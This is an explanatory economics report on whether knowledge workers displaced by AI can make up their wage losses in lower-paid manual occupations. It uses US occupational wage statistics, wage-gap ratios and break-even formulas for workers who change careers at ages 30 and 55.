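# Can displaced knowledge workers make up their wage losses in lower-paid occupations?

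## The question and the terms it needs

When an employer automates a job, the person who held it has to look for work that still needs people. Economists call this job displacement. Since the first widely used AI chatbots appeared in late 2022, worry about displacement has spread to well-paid office and professional workers. AI systems can now write, program and analyse, and many of the jobs that are still hard to automate are physical or in-person and pay less.

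Suppose a software company in the United States gives its programming to AI systems and eliminates a developer's job. Other software companies are doing the same, so the developer considers construction, where employers still need people on site but pay them less. Could construction work eventually restore the developer's old income? It might, either because the developer advances in the trade or because construction pay rises once automation has made the rest of the economy more productive. The answer depends a lot on how much more the old job paid.

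### Three meanings of "offset"

The claim that higher pay in the remaining jobs will "offset" the loss can mean three things, which people often confuse. It can mean that displaced workers recover their old wages, that the average wage across all workers does not fall, or that total pay to labour does not fall, either in dollars or as a share of economic output.

Suppose five people do desk work for $100,000 a year and five do manual work for $50,000. One desk worker loses their job and takes up manual work, and manual pay rises by a fifth, to $60,000. That worker now earns 40 percent less, but the average wage has risen from $75,000 to $76,000. If the worker had found no job and manual pay had still risen to $60,000, the average among the nine people still employed would be even higher, about $77,800, but total pay would have fallen from $750,000 to $700,000.

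The average rose because the five people already in manual work gained $10,000 each, while the mover lost $40,000. Averages can mislead in real data for a similar reason. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), average wages rise in the occupations most exposed to AI, but only because the workers who remain there are older and more educated, not because the same workers got higher pay.

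Total pay can also grow in dollars while shrinking as a share of value added. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the economists Autor and Thompson (2026) estimate that labour receives roughly 60 percent of value added in industrialised countries. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises wages but reduces labour's share when it can replace labour fairly easily, though not too easily, because output then grows faster than pay.

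Measuring a displaced developer's wage loss in a new occupation requires a baseline. This could be the developer's last wage before losing the job, adjusted for inflation, or the wage the developer would be earning now if the job had survived. The second is harder to match for someone in mid-career who still had raises to come.

### Displaced workers and the occupations they move between

A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the job, or the employer's need for it, has gone, not because of personal performance. The official American count uses a more precise definition. It covers employees aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was not enough work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. The count comes from a survey that the government has run every second January since 1984, most recently for the Bureau of Labor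 Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026). The agency reports separately on "long-tenured" workers, who had been with their employer for at least three years.

That definition leaves out the self-employed, so a freelance programmer whose clients switch to AI isn't counted. The questionnaire also doesn't list automation as a reason for losing a job. A developer replaced by an AI system would most likely answer that the employer had abolished the position, as would someone whose employer had merged two departments to save money.

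Cognitive occupations are professional, managerial, sales and office occupations. "Knowledge workers" are mainly the professional and managerial group. Manual occupations are those that people do with the body or in person: construction, repair, production, transport, care support, food, cleaning, protection, personal services and farm work. They can require any level of skill, so both electricians and dishwashers are included.

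Classifying work by occupation is coarse, because one job can mix cognitive and manual tasks. Autor and Thompson treat every job as a bundle of tasks, and their plumber estimates costs, orders supplies and schedules appointments as well as fixing pipes. Registered nursing counts as cognitive because it is a professional occupation, though much of the job happens at a bedside. In *Intelligence saturation*, the computer scientist Kording instead separates out the work people can do remotely, purely by processing information. That is probably a better way to judge what AI can take over. But occupations are the practical unit here, because the government publishes pay by occupation and a person who loses a job has to take on all the tasks of another.

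The origin occupation is the one a displaced worker leaves, and the destination occupation is the one the worker enters. The wage gap, R, compares them:

$$R = \frac{\text{average pay in the origin occupation}}{\text{average pay in the destination occupation}}$$

R = 2 means the old occupation paid twice as much as the new one, as in the ten-person example before manual pay rose. R compares pay between occupations, and one person's pay can fall by more than R implies. In CitriniResearch's invented scenario, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a product manager's pay drops from $180,000 to $45,000 when she becomes an Uber driver, but she was senior in the first job and new to the second.

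### Why AI changes the direction of movement

For decades, workplace technology mostly did not displace people like the developer. *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* (Kinder, Briggs and colleagues, 2024) summarises how machines and software replaced routine skills, which were common in middle-paid and some low-paid jobs, and made higher-paid workers' judgement and analysis more useful.

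Autor and Thompson trace this to the way people program computers. A programmer ordinarily has to spell out every step in advance, and people cannot spell out much of what they do well, such as making a persuasive argument. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox, after Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we know more than we can tell." Bookkeeping follows rules that someone can write down, so software could take over much of it early. Modern AI learns from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down. Professional work therefore loses much of the protection that its unwritten knowledge gave it.

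Physical work remains better protected from AI than knowledge work. Kinder and colleagues described generative AI in October 2024 as mostly "disembodied", and expected it to disrupt physical blue-collar work very little unless robotics made a breakthrough. Workers are therefore under pressure to move from computer-based jobs to physical ones, such as construction or care work. Stull (2025), in *How might AI shape the future of work?*, reports that Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu also expect automation to reach tasks that rely on intelligence first, and people to move towards physical jobs.

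Calling this a "reversal" is fair only when comparing AI with the computer era. Autor and Thompson point out that early factories also destroyed skilled livelihoods, such as handloom weaving, and left people with simpler work. AI also affects lower-paid workers. Kinder and colleagues place office and administrative support, where computers had already reduced employment, among the most affected fields. Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence* similarly finds that exposure to AI rises only slightly with earnings. A payroll clerk who moves to manual work may face a much smaller wage gap than a developer who does the same.

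"Exposure" is a technical term. AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or change. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, give an exact version. A task is exposed if a current AI system could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. It scores 1 if a general-purpose system can manage that alone, 0 if the time saving is out of reach, and ½ if the saving would need further software, internal company data or the ability to interpret images. An occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by working time:

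$$\text{exposure} = \sum_i (\text{share of time on task } i) \times (\text{score of task } i)$$

Say a developer spends 60 percent of the week on code that AI can speed up on its own, 20 percent on work inside company systems that AI would need special software to speed up, and 20 percent with clients in person. The score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ + 0.2 × 0 = 0.7. The ½ is a convention. Giving no credit for software that nobody has built yet would make the score 0.6, and giving full credit would make it 0.8. Mouchel and colleagues think no data can settle which is right.

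An exposure score of 0.7 does not mean a 70 percent chance of losing the job. Mouchel and colleagues state that exposure is not displacement, adoption or a wage forecast. Autor and Thompson's account of jobs as bundles of tasks helps explain why, since pay could move in opposite directions in two occupations with the same score. If AI takes over the simpler tasks in an occupation, the people who remain concentrate on the expert ones, fewer people qualify, and pay tends to rise. Pay tends to fall if AI takes over the expert tasks, because more people can do what is left.

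Exposure also differs from usage, which is what workers already do with AI. According to a 2026 review from Brookings, the Washington research institute, several clerical occupations rank high on exposure and low on current usage. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* calls exposure scores "conjecture" rather than measurements. That seems right when the scores are used as forecasts, though they remain a reasonable guide to where AI could be applied first.

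Exposure scores also rate one job at a time, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out, and don't show someone changing occupation which other jobs are open to them or whether those jobs are at risk too. If AI displaced only programmers, the developer could look for a related desk job at similar pay. Construction becomes a serious option when those jobs are shrinking too, or when too many people are applying for them.

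### The steps of a move

Part of the displaced developer's salary was for knowledge of one company's systems and one industry's customers, which a building contractor has no reason to pay for. Someone with fifteen years at the same firm usually has more of this pay to lose than someone with two, so the separate figures for long-tenured workers are useful.

The developer then starts searching, probably for another programming job first. Each month of searching costs a month's pay, less any unemployment benefit. Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2021), in *Job Displacement and Job Mobility*, attribute the wide differences in what people earn after changing jobs to the time spent without work rather than to displacement itself. In Huckfeldt's model, from *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, employers become choosier in a recession, and some unemployed workers then do best to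 look for jobs that need less skill than their old ones. Automation across a whole profession could plausibly have the same effect without a recession, if hundreds of programmers were competing for each remaining post.

The developer starts in construction as a labourer or an apprentice. Average pay there includes supervisors and electricians with decades of experience, so a newcomer can expect to earn less than the average. The newcomer shortfall is the fraction by which a newcomer's pay falls below that average. Some trades require a licence or an apprenticeship before a person may do the better-paid work. Autor and Thompson list trade apprenticeships among the arrangements that give novices supervised experience, and add that some of these arrangements pay the learner nothing or even charge a fee. Wages also depend on how many others arrive at the same time. *AI and Shared Prosperity*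 (2021) explains that displaced workers who compete for new jobs push down wages in the sector they enter, which affects the people already there as well as the newcomers.

Learning narrows the shortfall, at a speed that depends on the trade and the worker's existing skills. A developer who has run large projects may find estimating and scheduling easy but roofing hard. Later wage growth comes from the worker's own promotion and from increases in the occupation's general pay. General pay rises if demand for building grows faster than the supply of people able to do it, and it may stall if displaced workers keep entering the occupation. Age also limits how much workers can recover, because a 58-year-old may retire before the training has paid for itself, while a 30-year-old has decades to make up early losses.

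Some people never get through these steps and stay unemployed or stop looking for work. The average wage then excludes them, but their lost pay still reduces total earnings.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Most research on AI and employment so far has dealt with labour demand, meaning the jobs and skills employers will pay for. Brookings lists moves between jobs among the areas that have received too little attention. The evidence on moves like the developer's therefore comes largely from studies that economists did for other purposes, and each kind of study covers part of the question.

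The gap R for a pair of occupations comes from wage statistics. These statistics describe people who already work in the occupations, so they show little about what a 45-year-old beginner would earn. R and an estimate of the newcomer shortfall can be used to calculate a threshold, which is how much pay in the destination occupation would have to rise for the mover to break even. Economists use models to estimate whether pay would rise that much. The models include both the extra demand for human work in a richer economy and the crowding of displaced workers into the remaining jobs. The results depend heavily on how easily one kind of work can substitute for another.

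Surveys and earnings records provide evidence on what displaced workers went on to earn. Interviewers for the Bureau's survey ask why the job ended, how long the person went without work, whether unemployment benefits ran out, whether the person relocated to find a job, and what the old job paid and the current one pays. But they ask only once, in January, about jobs lost at any time in the previous three calendar years, so some respondents may have spent three years in a new trade while others have been searching for only three weeks. The survey misses most later wage growth, and researchers need records that follow the same people for longer to measure it.

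Surveys and records are limited as evidence about AI because the people in them lost their jobs for many reasons, and many entered new occupations without large numbers of others from the same profession doing so too. If AI displaced a large part of several professions within a few years, wages in the destination occupations could respond in ways that data from ordinary years would not show. Earlier waves of automation did displace many people at once, so they are the closest thing to a test, though most of those people started from lower pay than a software developer does.

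## Pay in cognitive and manual occupations: US statistics

To calculate R, we need average pay in both occupations. The standard American source is the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey, in which the government asks employers how many people they have in each occupation and what those people earn. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the latest results in *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which covers about 830 occupations as of May 2025.

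### How the Bureau collects the figures

Every May and November the Bureau contacts a new panel of nearly 190,000 workplaces. It combines six panels into one set of estimates, so the May 2025 figures include replies going back to November 2022. The full sample covers about 1.1 million workplaces with 84.7 million employees, roughly 55 percent of national employment. About a third of the sampled workplaces did not reply. The Bureau estimates jobs and pay for those workplaces, and for workplaces outside the sample, from similar ones that did reply, usually ten. It also adjusts older wages to May 2025 levels.

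Combining three years of replies makes it possible to publish figures for small occupations, but it also makes the estimates slow to reflect change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook, *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, gives the example of May 2020, when five of the six panels predated the COVID-19 pandemic and the estimates showed only part of its effect. If employers had cut programmers' pay sharply in early 2025, only one of the six panels would have reflected the cut.

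Employers classify people by the work they do, regardless of their training. A developer who became a carpenter would count as a carpenter, with no record of the earlier job. Apprentices count in the occupation they are training for, so the average pay for electricians, for example, already includes apprentices' lower pay.

The survey leaves out the self-employed, people who work for private households, the armed forces and most of agriculture. It therefore doesn't count a displaced manager who drives for a ride-hailing company as a contractor, or a self-employed plumber.

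### The 22 major groups

The Bureau sorts the 830 occupations into 22 major groups. Ten are professional or managerial, two are sales and office work, and the other ten are manual. The table gives each group's share of the 155.5 million jobs and its mean and median hourly wages. Half the jobs in a group pay less than its median.

| Major group, May 2025 | Share of jobs | Mean hourly wage | Median hourly wage |
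|---|---|---|---|
| **Professional and managerial** | | | |
| Management | 7.2% | $69.84 | $60.83 |
| Legal | 0.8% | $67.07 | $49.28 |
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | $57.73 | $52.54 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 6.3% | $52.26 | $41.60 |
| Architecture and engineering | 1.7% | $51.36 | $47.85 |
| Business and financial operations | 6.8% | $45.78 | $39.74 |
| Life, physical and social science | 0.9% | $45.48 | $39.68 |
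| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 1.3% | $38.36 | $30.17 |
| Education and library | 5.9% | $32.47 | $29.12 |
| Community and social service | 1.7% | $30.49 | $28.03 |
| **Sales and office** | | | |
| Sales | 8.6% | $26.43 | $18.52 |
| Office and administrative support | 11.4% | $24.79 | $22.81 |
| **Manual** | | | |
| Construction and extraction | 4.1% | $31.42 | $28.63 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 3.9% | $30.44 | $28.66 |
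| Protective service | 2.4% | $29.19 | $24.08 |
| Production | 5.5% | $24.81 | $22.59 |
| Transportation and material moving | 8.8% | $23.96 | $21.32 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.3% | $19.96 | $17.61 |
| Personal care and service | 2.1% | $19.74 | $17.51 |
| Building and grounds cleaning and maintenance | 2.9% | $19.66 | $18.12 |
| Healthcare support | 5.1% | $19.62 | $18.43 |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | $17.86 | $16.85 |
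| **All occupations** | 100% | $33.54 | $24.51 |

Pay in cognitive and manual occupations overlaps. Construction workers earn slightly more on average than people in community and social service, and nearly as much as people in education. Sales and office workers, who are cognitive workers under the definition, earn less than people in construction, repair or protective service.

The groups also mix different kinds of work. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2025 Occupation Profiles*, sales includes cashiers, and office support includes couriers and postal workers. Cashiers, counter clerks and retail salespeople hold 57 percent of all sales jobs. Most of them work in person, at an average of $17.46 an hour.

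### From 22 groups to one wage gap

An average for several groups has to count each group in proportion to its jobs. With $n_i$ for the number of jobs in group $i$ and $w_i$ for its mean wage, the employment-weighted average is

$$\bar{w} = \frac{\sum_i n_i w_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

The numerator is the total employers pay for one hour of work by everyone in the groups. For sales, it is 13.42 million jobs times $26.43, or about $354.8 million. For office support, it is 17.75 million jobs times $24.79, or about $440.1 million. The total is $794.9 million for 31.18 million jobs, an average of $25.50 an hour. The same steps for the other groups, using unrounded job counts, give the following results.

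| Category | Jobs (millions) | Pay for one hour ($ millions) | Mean hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 55.97 | 2,821.3 | $50.41 |
| Sales and office | 31.18 | 794.9 | $25.50 |
| All cognitive | 87.14 | 3,616.2 | $41.50 |
| Manual | 68.35 | 1,599.3 | $23.40 |
| All occupations | 155.50 | 5,215.6 | $33.54 |

The last line matches the average the Bureau publishes, so no group is missing. Professional and managerial occupations account for 36 percent of jobs, sales and office occupations for 20 percent, and manual occupations for 44 percent.

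The average professional job therefore pays about 2.15 times as much as the average manual job (50.41 / 23.40), which means the manual job pays 54 percent less. The ratio to manual pay is 1.77 for all cognitive work and only 1.09 for sales and office work alone.

Without weighting by employment, average pay is $45.17 across the twelve cognitive groups and $23.67 across the ten manual groups, a ratio of 1.91 instead of 1.77. The unweighted cognitive average is too high because it underweights sales and office support, two lower-paid groups that have 36 percent of cognitive jobs. For professionals alone, omitting the weights lowers the ratio to 2.07, because management is both the best-paid and the largest of the ten groups.

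The gap also depends on who counts as a knowledge worker. Nurses, doctors and teachers do much of their work in person, and AI may not displace them as it displaces programmers. Without the healthcare and education groups, the professional average rises to $54.33 and the gap to 2.32. Nearly all of that increase comes from removing education, because healthcare practitioners earn close to the professional average. Leaving cashiers and other retail sales workers out of the cognitive category raises the gap for all cognitive work from 1.77 to 1.87. These alternatives are as defensible as the standard grouping, so the second decimal place means little.

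### The gap for particular moves

The averages for professional and manual jobs don't describe any real worker's job change, so the next table uses mean hourly wages for more specific moves, including those of the software developer and the payroll clerk.

| Origin occupation | Destination occupation | Wage gap (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Average professional or manager ($50.41) | Food preparation and serving ($17.86) | 2.82 |
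| Average professional or manager ($50.41) | Construction or repair ($30.94) | 1.63 |
| Software developer ($71.20) | Home health or personal care aide ($17.36) | 4.10 |
| Software developer ($71.20) | Construction labourer ($25.02) | 2.85 |
| Software developer ($71.20) | Electrician ($34.37) | 2.07 |
| Software developer ($71.20) | Elevator installer or repairer ($52.80) | 1.35 |
| Payroll clerk ($28.67) | Construction labourer ($25.02) | 1.15 |
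| Payroll clerk ($28.67) | Electrician ($34.37) | 0.83 |
| Average office support worker ($24.79) | Construction ($31.42) | 0.79 |

A gap below 1 means that the destination occupation pays more on average. The payroll clerk could in principle earn more by becoming an electrician, even if electricians' pay never rose. For some professionals, the gap is only slightly above 1. Elementary school teachers average $72,650 a year and electricians $71,490, a gap of 1.02.

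An office worker who moves into construction may still earn less at first. Construction helpers, who assist skilled tradespeople, average $21.46 an hour, so an office worker who starts as a helper would take a pay cut of about 13 percent. The construction average of $31.42 also includes more than 800,000 supervisors, who average $41.56. Without them, it is $29.95.

If large numbers of professionals had to move at once, most could not count on the better-paid trades, which have relatively few jobs. Elevator work would reduce the developer's pay least, but the country has only about 24,000 such jobs and 1.7 million software developers. Home health and personal care is the largest occupation of all, with 4.3 million jobs, and has the widest gap in the table. Just over half of manual jobs are in food, transport and healthcare support, where combined pay averages $20.62 an hour and the gap for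 an average professional is 2.44. Construction and repair, where the gap is 1.63, have only 18 percent of manual jobs.

### Means, medians and the spread within occupations

A few very high salaries can pull the mean well above what most people earn. WageDex, a website that compiles the Bureau's figures, calculates in *Average Salary in the U.S.* that the mean across all American jobs is 37 percent above the median. The difference is 43 percent in sales and 36 percent in legal work, but only 10 percent in construction and 6 percent in repair.

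The gap is therefore smaller when measured with medians. Weighting the group medians by jobs gives $43.43 for professional and managerial work and $21.33 for manual work, a ratio of 2.04. The ratio to manual work is 1.66 for all cognitive work and 0.98 for sales and office work, so the typical clerk or salesperson earns slightly less than the typical manual worker. These averages of group medians only approximate the median for everyone in each category, which can't be calculated exactly from the Bureau's published group figures.

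Means are the right measure for calculating changes in the average wage across the economy, because a mean multiplied by the number of workers gives total pay. Medians are a better guide to the pay of a typical displaced worker.

Medians don't show how much pay varies within an occupation. The median software developer earned $135,980 a year in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, while a tenth earned less than $82,460 and a tenth more than $214,670. The bureau's *Electricians* gives a median of $63,190, with a tenth earning less than $42,640 and a tenth more than $108,510.

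The median developer earns 2.15 times as much as the median electrician, coincidentally the same ratio as between all professional and all manual work. The ratio would be 1.30 for a developer at the 10th percentile who eventually earned the median for electricians, and the best-paid tenth of electricians earn more than that developer did. For a median developer who started at the 10th percentile for electricians, it would be 3.19. The higher ratio is probably closer to the first year of a real move, because apprentices earn less than trained electricians and the Bureau counts them in the same occupation. Electricians' helpers, whom it counts separately, average $44,080 a year, 38 percent below the mean for electricians.

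Pay also varies with the employer's industry. Developers earn a median of $164,550 at software publishers and $132,050 at firms that design computer systems for clients. Electricians earn a median of $79,820 in government and $61,570 at electrical contractors. Depending on which industries are compared, the developers' median is 1.65 to 2.67 times the electricians' median.

### Hours, overtime and benefits

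The Bureau's wage figures include tips, commissions and hazard pay. They exclude overtime pay, extra pay for night shifts, employer-paid benefits, and bonuses that do not depend on output, such as year-end bonuses. These exclusions can make the pay gap between cognitive and manual occupations look larger or smaller than it is.

Overtime is common among electricians. An electrician who earns the average wage of $34.37 an hour and works 45 hours a week, with the last five paid at time and a half, makes about $1,633 a week, compared with $1,375 for 40 hours. A developer working 40 hours then earns 1.74 times as much as the electrician, down from 2.07 times, but the electrician is working five more hours. If the developer used to receive a large annual bonus, including it would widen the gap again.

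Part-time work can affect annual pay more than overtime does. The Bureau calculates most annual wages by multiplying the hourly wage by 2,080, the hours in a full-time year. Waiters average $19.26 an hour, or $40,060 a year by this method, but a waiter who can only get 25 hours a week earns about $25,000. A developer who takes that job would previously have earned 3.7 times as much per hour and 5.9 times as much per year. Most teachers work fewer than 2,080 hours a year, so dividing their annual salaries by that number understates their hourly pay.

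The Current Population Survey, a survey of households, measures pay differently from the employer survey. The Department of Labor's *Earnings* explains that it includes any overtime pay that people usually receive. WageDex reports that the survey's median for full-time employees was $1,232 a week in the third quarter of 2026, or about $64,000 over a year. The employer survey's median for all jobs was $50,980 in May 2025. WageDex attributes the difference mainly to the household figure leaving out part-time jobs. Comparing the developer's pay from one survey with the electrician's from the other could therefore produce a misleading gap.

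Data on benefits come from a separate source, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation*, which covers what employers spend per hour on wages, paid leave, insurance and other benefits. A developer who moves from a job with health insurance to one without it loses more than the difference in wages.

### Why the raw gap is not one person's loss

All the gaps so far are raw, meaning they compare different people doing different jobs. To estimate what a developer would lose by becoming an electrician, we would need to know what that person could earn in each occupation.

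The national pay gap between professional and manual jobs can differ from the pay cut a displaced worker would take, partly because wages vary by location. Registered nurses average about $77,000 a year in Alabama and $150,280 in California, 1.95 times as much. If professional jobs are more concentrated than manual jobs in high-wage states, location explains part of the national gap. For a developer who stays in the same city, local wages in both occupations are a better guide. Someone who has to leave an expensive city to find work might take a larger pay cut but also pay less rent.

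People in the two occupations also differ in education and experience. Developers typically need a bachelor's degree, while electricians need a high school diploma and usually a four- or five-year apprenticeship. Researchers can compare people of the same education and age, but they need household data because the employer survey classifies jobs and not the people in them. A comparison restricted to graduates will show a larger pay gap if a degree raises pay in software but adds nothing to an electrician's wage.

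Experience creates a similar difficulty, since even a senior developer would start in construction as a beginner. The Bureau of Labor Statistics combines the employer survey with its National Compensation Survey to estimate average wages within an occupation by level of work, full-time or part-time status, and union status. These estimates are closer to a beginner's pay than the occupation's overall average.

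Self-selection is harder to correct for. People tend to choose work they expect to be good at, so today's electricians are not a random sample of everyone who could have trained as one. We can write the raw gap as a product of two ratios, with each term an average:

$$R = \frac{\text{developers' pay as developers}}{\text{developers' pay as electricians}} \times \frac{\text{developers' pay as electricians}}{\text{electricians' pay as electricians}}$$

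The ratio on the left measures what developers would lose by becoming electricians, and the ratio on the right compares what they would earn as electricians with what existing electricians earn. Wage statistics give only the product, 71.20 / 34.37 = 2.07, because they don't include what developers would earn as electricians.

If retrained developers averaged $40 an hour because some quickly became supervisors, the loss ratio would be 1.78, smaller than the raw gap. If they averaged only $28 because many were less suited to the work than the people who chose it, the ratio would be 2.54. Both cases fit the published wages equally well. The $28 case seems more likely for the early years, when developers lack experience and perhaps a licence, but this is a judgement about the trade that the survey can't confirm.

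The pay of former developers who already work as electricians would only partly show what displaced developers could earn in the trade. Many of those who already moved presumably did so because they liked the trade or expected to do well in it, so they may earn more than developers who are forced to move.

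## How much pay must rise for a displaced worker to break even

The average professional job pays 2.15 times as much as the average manual job, so manual pay would have to rise by 115 percent to match what professionals earn now. A displaced professional usually needs a bigger rise, because newcomers to manual work earn less than the average manual worker. The rise needed may be smaller if pay in the old occupation was going to fall anyway, or if prices fall.

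### The break-even condition

Let $W$ be average pay in the destination occupation today. A worker who earned the average in the origin occupation used to get $R \times W$. If pay in the destination occupation rises by a fraction $g$, its average becomes $W(1+g)$. A newcomer earns a fraction $p$ less than that, or $W(1+g)(1-p)$. The mover breaks even when the new wage is at least as high as the old one:

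$$W(1+g)(1-p) \ge R \times W$$

Dividing both sides by $W$ gives the condition, and rearranging it gives the rise in pay that the mover needs:

$$(1+g)(1-p) \ge R \qquad\text{or}\qquad g \ge \frac{R}{1-p} - 1$$

The left side of the first inequality is also the break-even gap, the largest wage gap that a given rise in pay can make up. If pay rises by 20 percent and newcomers earn 20 percent less than the average, the break-even gap is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Even after the rise, a newcomer earns 4 percent less than today's average in the destination occupation.

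This arithmetic takes $g$ as given and can't show whether pay would rise by that much, or at all, when many displaced workers enter lower-paid occupations at the same time.

The table gives the rise in destination pay that a mover needs for several wage gaps and newcomer shortfalls.

| Move | R | No shortfall | p = 10% | p = 20% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk to electrician | 0.83 | −17% | −8% | 4% | 38% |
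| Payroll clerk to construction labourer | 1.15 | 15% | 28% | 44% | 92% |
| Average professional to construction or repair | 1.63 | 63% | 81% | 104% | 172% |
| Average professional to average manual job | 2.15 | 115% | 139% | 169% | 258% |
| Software developer to construction labourer | 2.85 | 185% | 217% | 256% | 375% |

A negative number means that pay could fall and the mover would still break even. For the payroll clerk who becomes an electrician, the number is negative only if the shortfall stays below about 17 percent.

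A shortfall adds more to the required rise when the gap is wider, because the formula divides the whole gap by $1-p$. A 20 percent shortfall adds 29 percentage points for the payroll clerk who becomes a labourer and 71 points for the developer who does the same.

Apprentice pay scales suggest how large $p$ is in the skilled trades. The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *Skilled Wage Rate Maps* (2026) explains that the state considers a scale adequate if it averages 60 percent of the skilled rate over the whole apprenticeship. For construction apprentices without a union contract, such a scale falls less than 40 percent short of the occupation's average wage, because the state takes the skilled rate from the top two-thirds of wages in the occupation. If the skilled rate were 15 percent higher than the average, 60 percent of it would be 69 percent of the average, a shortfall of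 31 percent. The state also treats its figure as a minimum, so employers may pay more.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper about firms that automate too much, has a similar threshold. In the paper, η is the share of lost wage income that displaced workers recover from new jobs, government payments or other sources, and automation raises total labour income only if η is above 1. For one worker with no other income, η equals $(1+g)(1-p)/R$. An average professional who takes an average manual job with a 20 percent shortfall, before any rise in pay, has an η of 0.8 / 2.15, or 0.37. According to the paper, η has consistently been below 1 in past episodes of displacement.

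### How long growth would take

Pay is unlikely to more than double at once, so it helps to convert the required rise into years. If real pay (pay adjusted for inflation) grows at a steady annual rate $a$, the number of years needed is

$$T = \frac{\ln\big(R/(1-p)\big)}{\ln(1+a)}$$

If pay rises 3 percent a year, a 2.15-fold gap takes about 26 years to close with no shortfall and 33 years with a permanent 20 percent shortfall. A 1.63-fold gap with no shortfall takes between 16 and 17 years.

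Three percent is fast by recent American standards. Real wages grew by about 0.9 percent a year over the past 20 years, according to the American Academy of Actuaries (2026). The Social Security Administration assumes future growth of about 1.14 percent a year in its *2026 Long Range Economic Assumptions* (2026). At those rates, the 2.15-fold gap would take 85 and 68 years to close, respectively, which is longer than a typical career.

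These figures also assume that the worker aims only to regain the old wage. If professional pay grew by 1 percent a year and manual pay by 3 percent, catching up with professional pay would take 39 years instead of 26. If both grew at the same rate, the gap would never close.

### A whole career, at 30 and at 55

The break-even condition compares wages at one moment. Whether a worker breaks even over a whole career also depends on the costs of job search and training and on how many working years are left.

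Economists add up money from different years by calculating its present value. At a real interest rate of 2 percent, $100 that arrives in a year is worth about $98 today, because $98 invested now would grow to $100. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan use this method in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* In their example, retraining costs $10,000 and raises pay by $2,000 a year. The present value of the extra pay, minus the cost of retraining, is $40,000 for a 30-year-old with 35 working years left, but only $15,700 for a 50-year-old with 15. The older worker would need a raise of about $3,900 a year to gain as much.

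The same method can compare a displaced developer's old career with a new one as an electrician. With $N$ years left until retirement, the mover breaks even over the whole career if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{m_t\,(1-p_t)(1+g_t)\,W}{(1+r)^t} - C \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{R \times W}{(1+r)^t}$$

In year $t$, $m_t$ is the fraction of the year that the person works, $p_t$ is the remaining shortfall and $g_t$ is the rise in electricians' pay since the move. $C$ is the cost of training and $r$ is the real interest rate. The results below rest on these assumptions:

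- **Old pay.** Both workers earned the average for developers, $148,100 a year, and would have kept earning it, after inflation, until they retired at 65. The 30-year-old has 35 years left and the 55-year-old has 10.
- **New pay.** Electricians average $71,490 a year, so R is 2.07. Overtime, benefits and taxes are left out for both occupations.
- **Time without work.** Each spends six months unemployed, without benefits, and then works full time every year.
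- **Training.** Each pays $10,000 at the start and learns on the job after that.
- **Shortfall.** It is 40 percent in the first year and shrinks by 4 percentage points a year, reaching zero in the eleventh.
- **Interest.** The real rate is 2 percent, and a year's pay arrives at the end of the year.

| | Age 30 | Age 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of staying a developer | $3.70 million | $1.33 million |
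| Present value of the move, if electricians' pay stays flat | $1.61 million | $0.47 million |
| Loss, if electricians' pay stays flat | 56% | 65% |
| Loss, if electricians' pay grows 3% a year | 24% | 58% |
| Immediate, permanent rise in electricians' pay needed to break even | 129% | 182% |

The wage gap alone would cost each worker 52 percent. Unemployment, training and the early shortfall add about 5 points to the younger worker's loss and 13 points to the older worker's. They add more to the older worker's loss because they come mostly in the first ten years, and that worker has only ten years left to work.

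The younger worker loses more in total, about $2.1 million compared with $0.9 million for the older worker, because the lower pay lasts longer. A long career helps a mover recover only if pay in the new occupation keeps rising. At 3 percent growth, the younger worker's annual pay passes the old salary at 54, but the roughly ten years of higher pay that follow don't make up for the earlier losses. Breaking even by 65 would take growth of about 4.4 percent a year for 35 years, nearly five times the recent American rate.

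The assumed six months without work is a little longer than the average in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed people by occupation, industry, and duration of unemployment*. People unemployed in 2025 who had lost or left management and professional jobs had been looking for work for 22.6 weeks on average, with a median of 10.1. They were still looking, so the figures don't show how long their searches lasted in the end.

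The ten-year estimate for reaching the average wage is a compromise between two kinds of evidence. The first is apprentices' pay, which rises quickly. The New York City Comptroller's *Construction Apprentice Prevailing Wage Schedule* (2026) lists hourly pay for apprentice electricians on public works as $19.25 in the first year and $33.50 in the last stage, which starts after five years. That is a rise of 74 percent. In IBEW Local 11's *Residential Wiring Agreement Rates* (2026), a union pay scale for people who wire homes, apprentices start at 60.5 percent of the full rate and reach 85 percent in the sixth period, a rise of about 40 percent.

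Across occupations in general, experience raises pay more slowly. *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital* (Kambourov and Manovskii, 2009) found that five years in an occupation are associated with wages 12 to 20 percent higher, other things being equal. A newcomer who started 40 percent below the average and gained only that much would still be 28 to 33 percent below it after five years. The 20 percent increase assumed here seems reasonable for someone who completes an apprenticeship and optimistic for someone who stays a helper.

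The interest rate makes little difference when pay is flat. Two percent is close to the long-term rates in *Real Discount Rates* (2023), a table from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Davis and von Wachter (2011) use 5 percent in their study of Americans who lost their jobs, and at that rate the two losses would be 58 and 66 percent.

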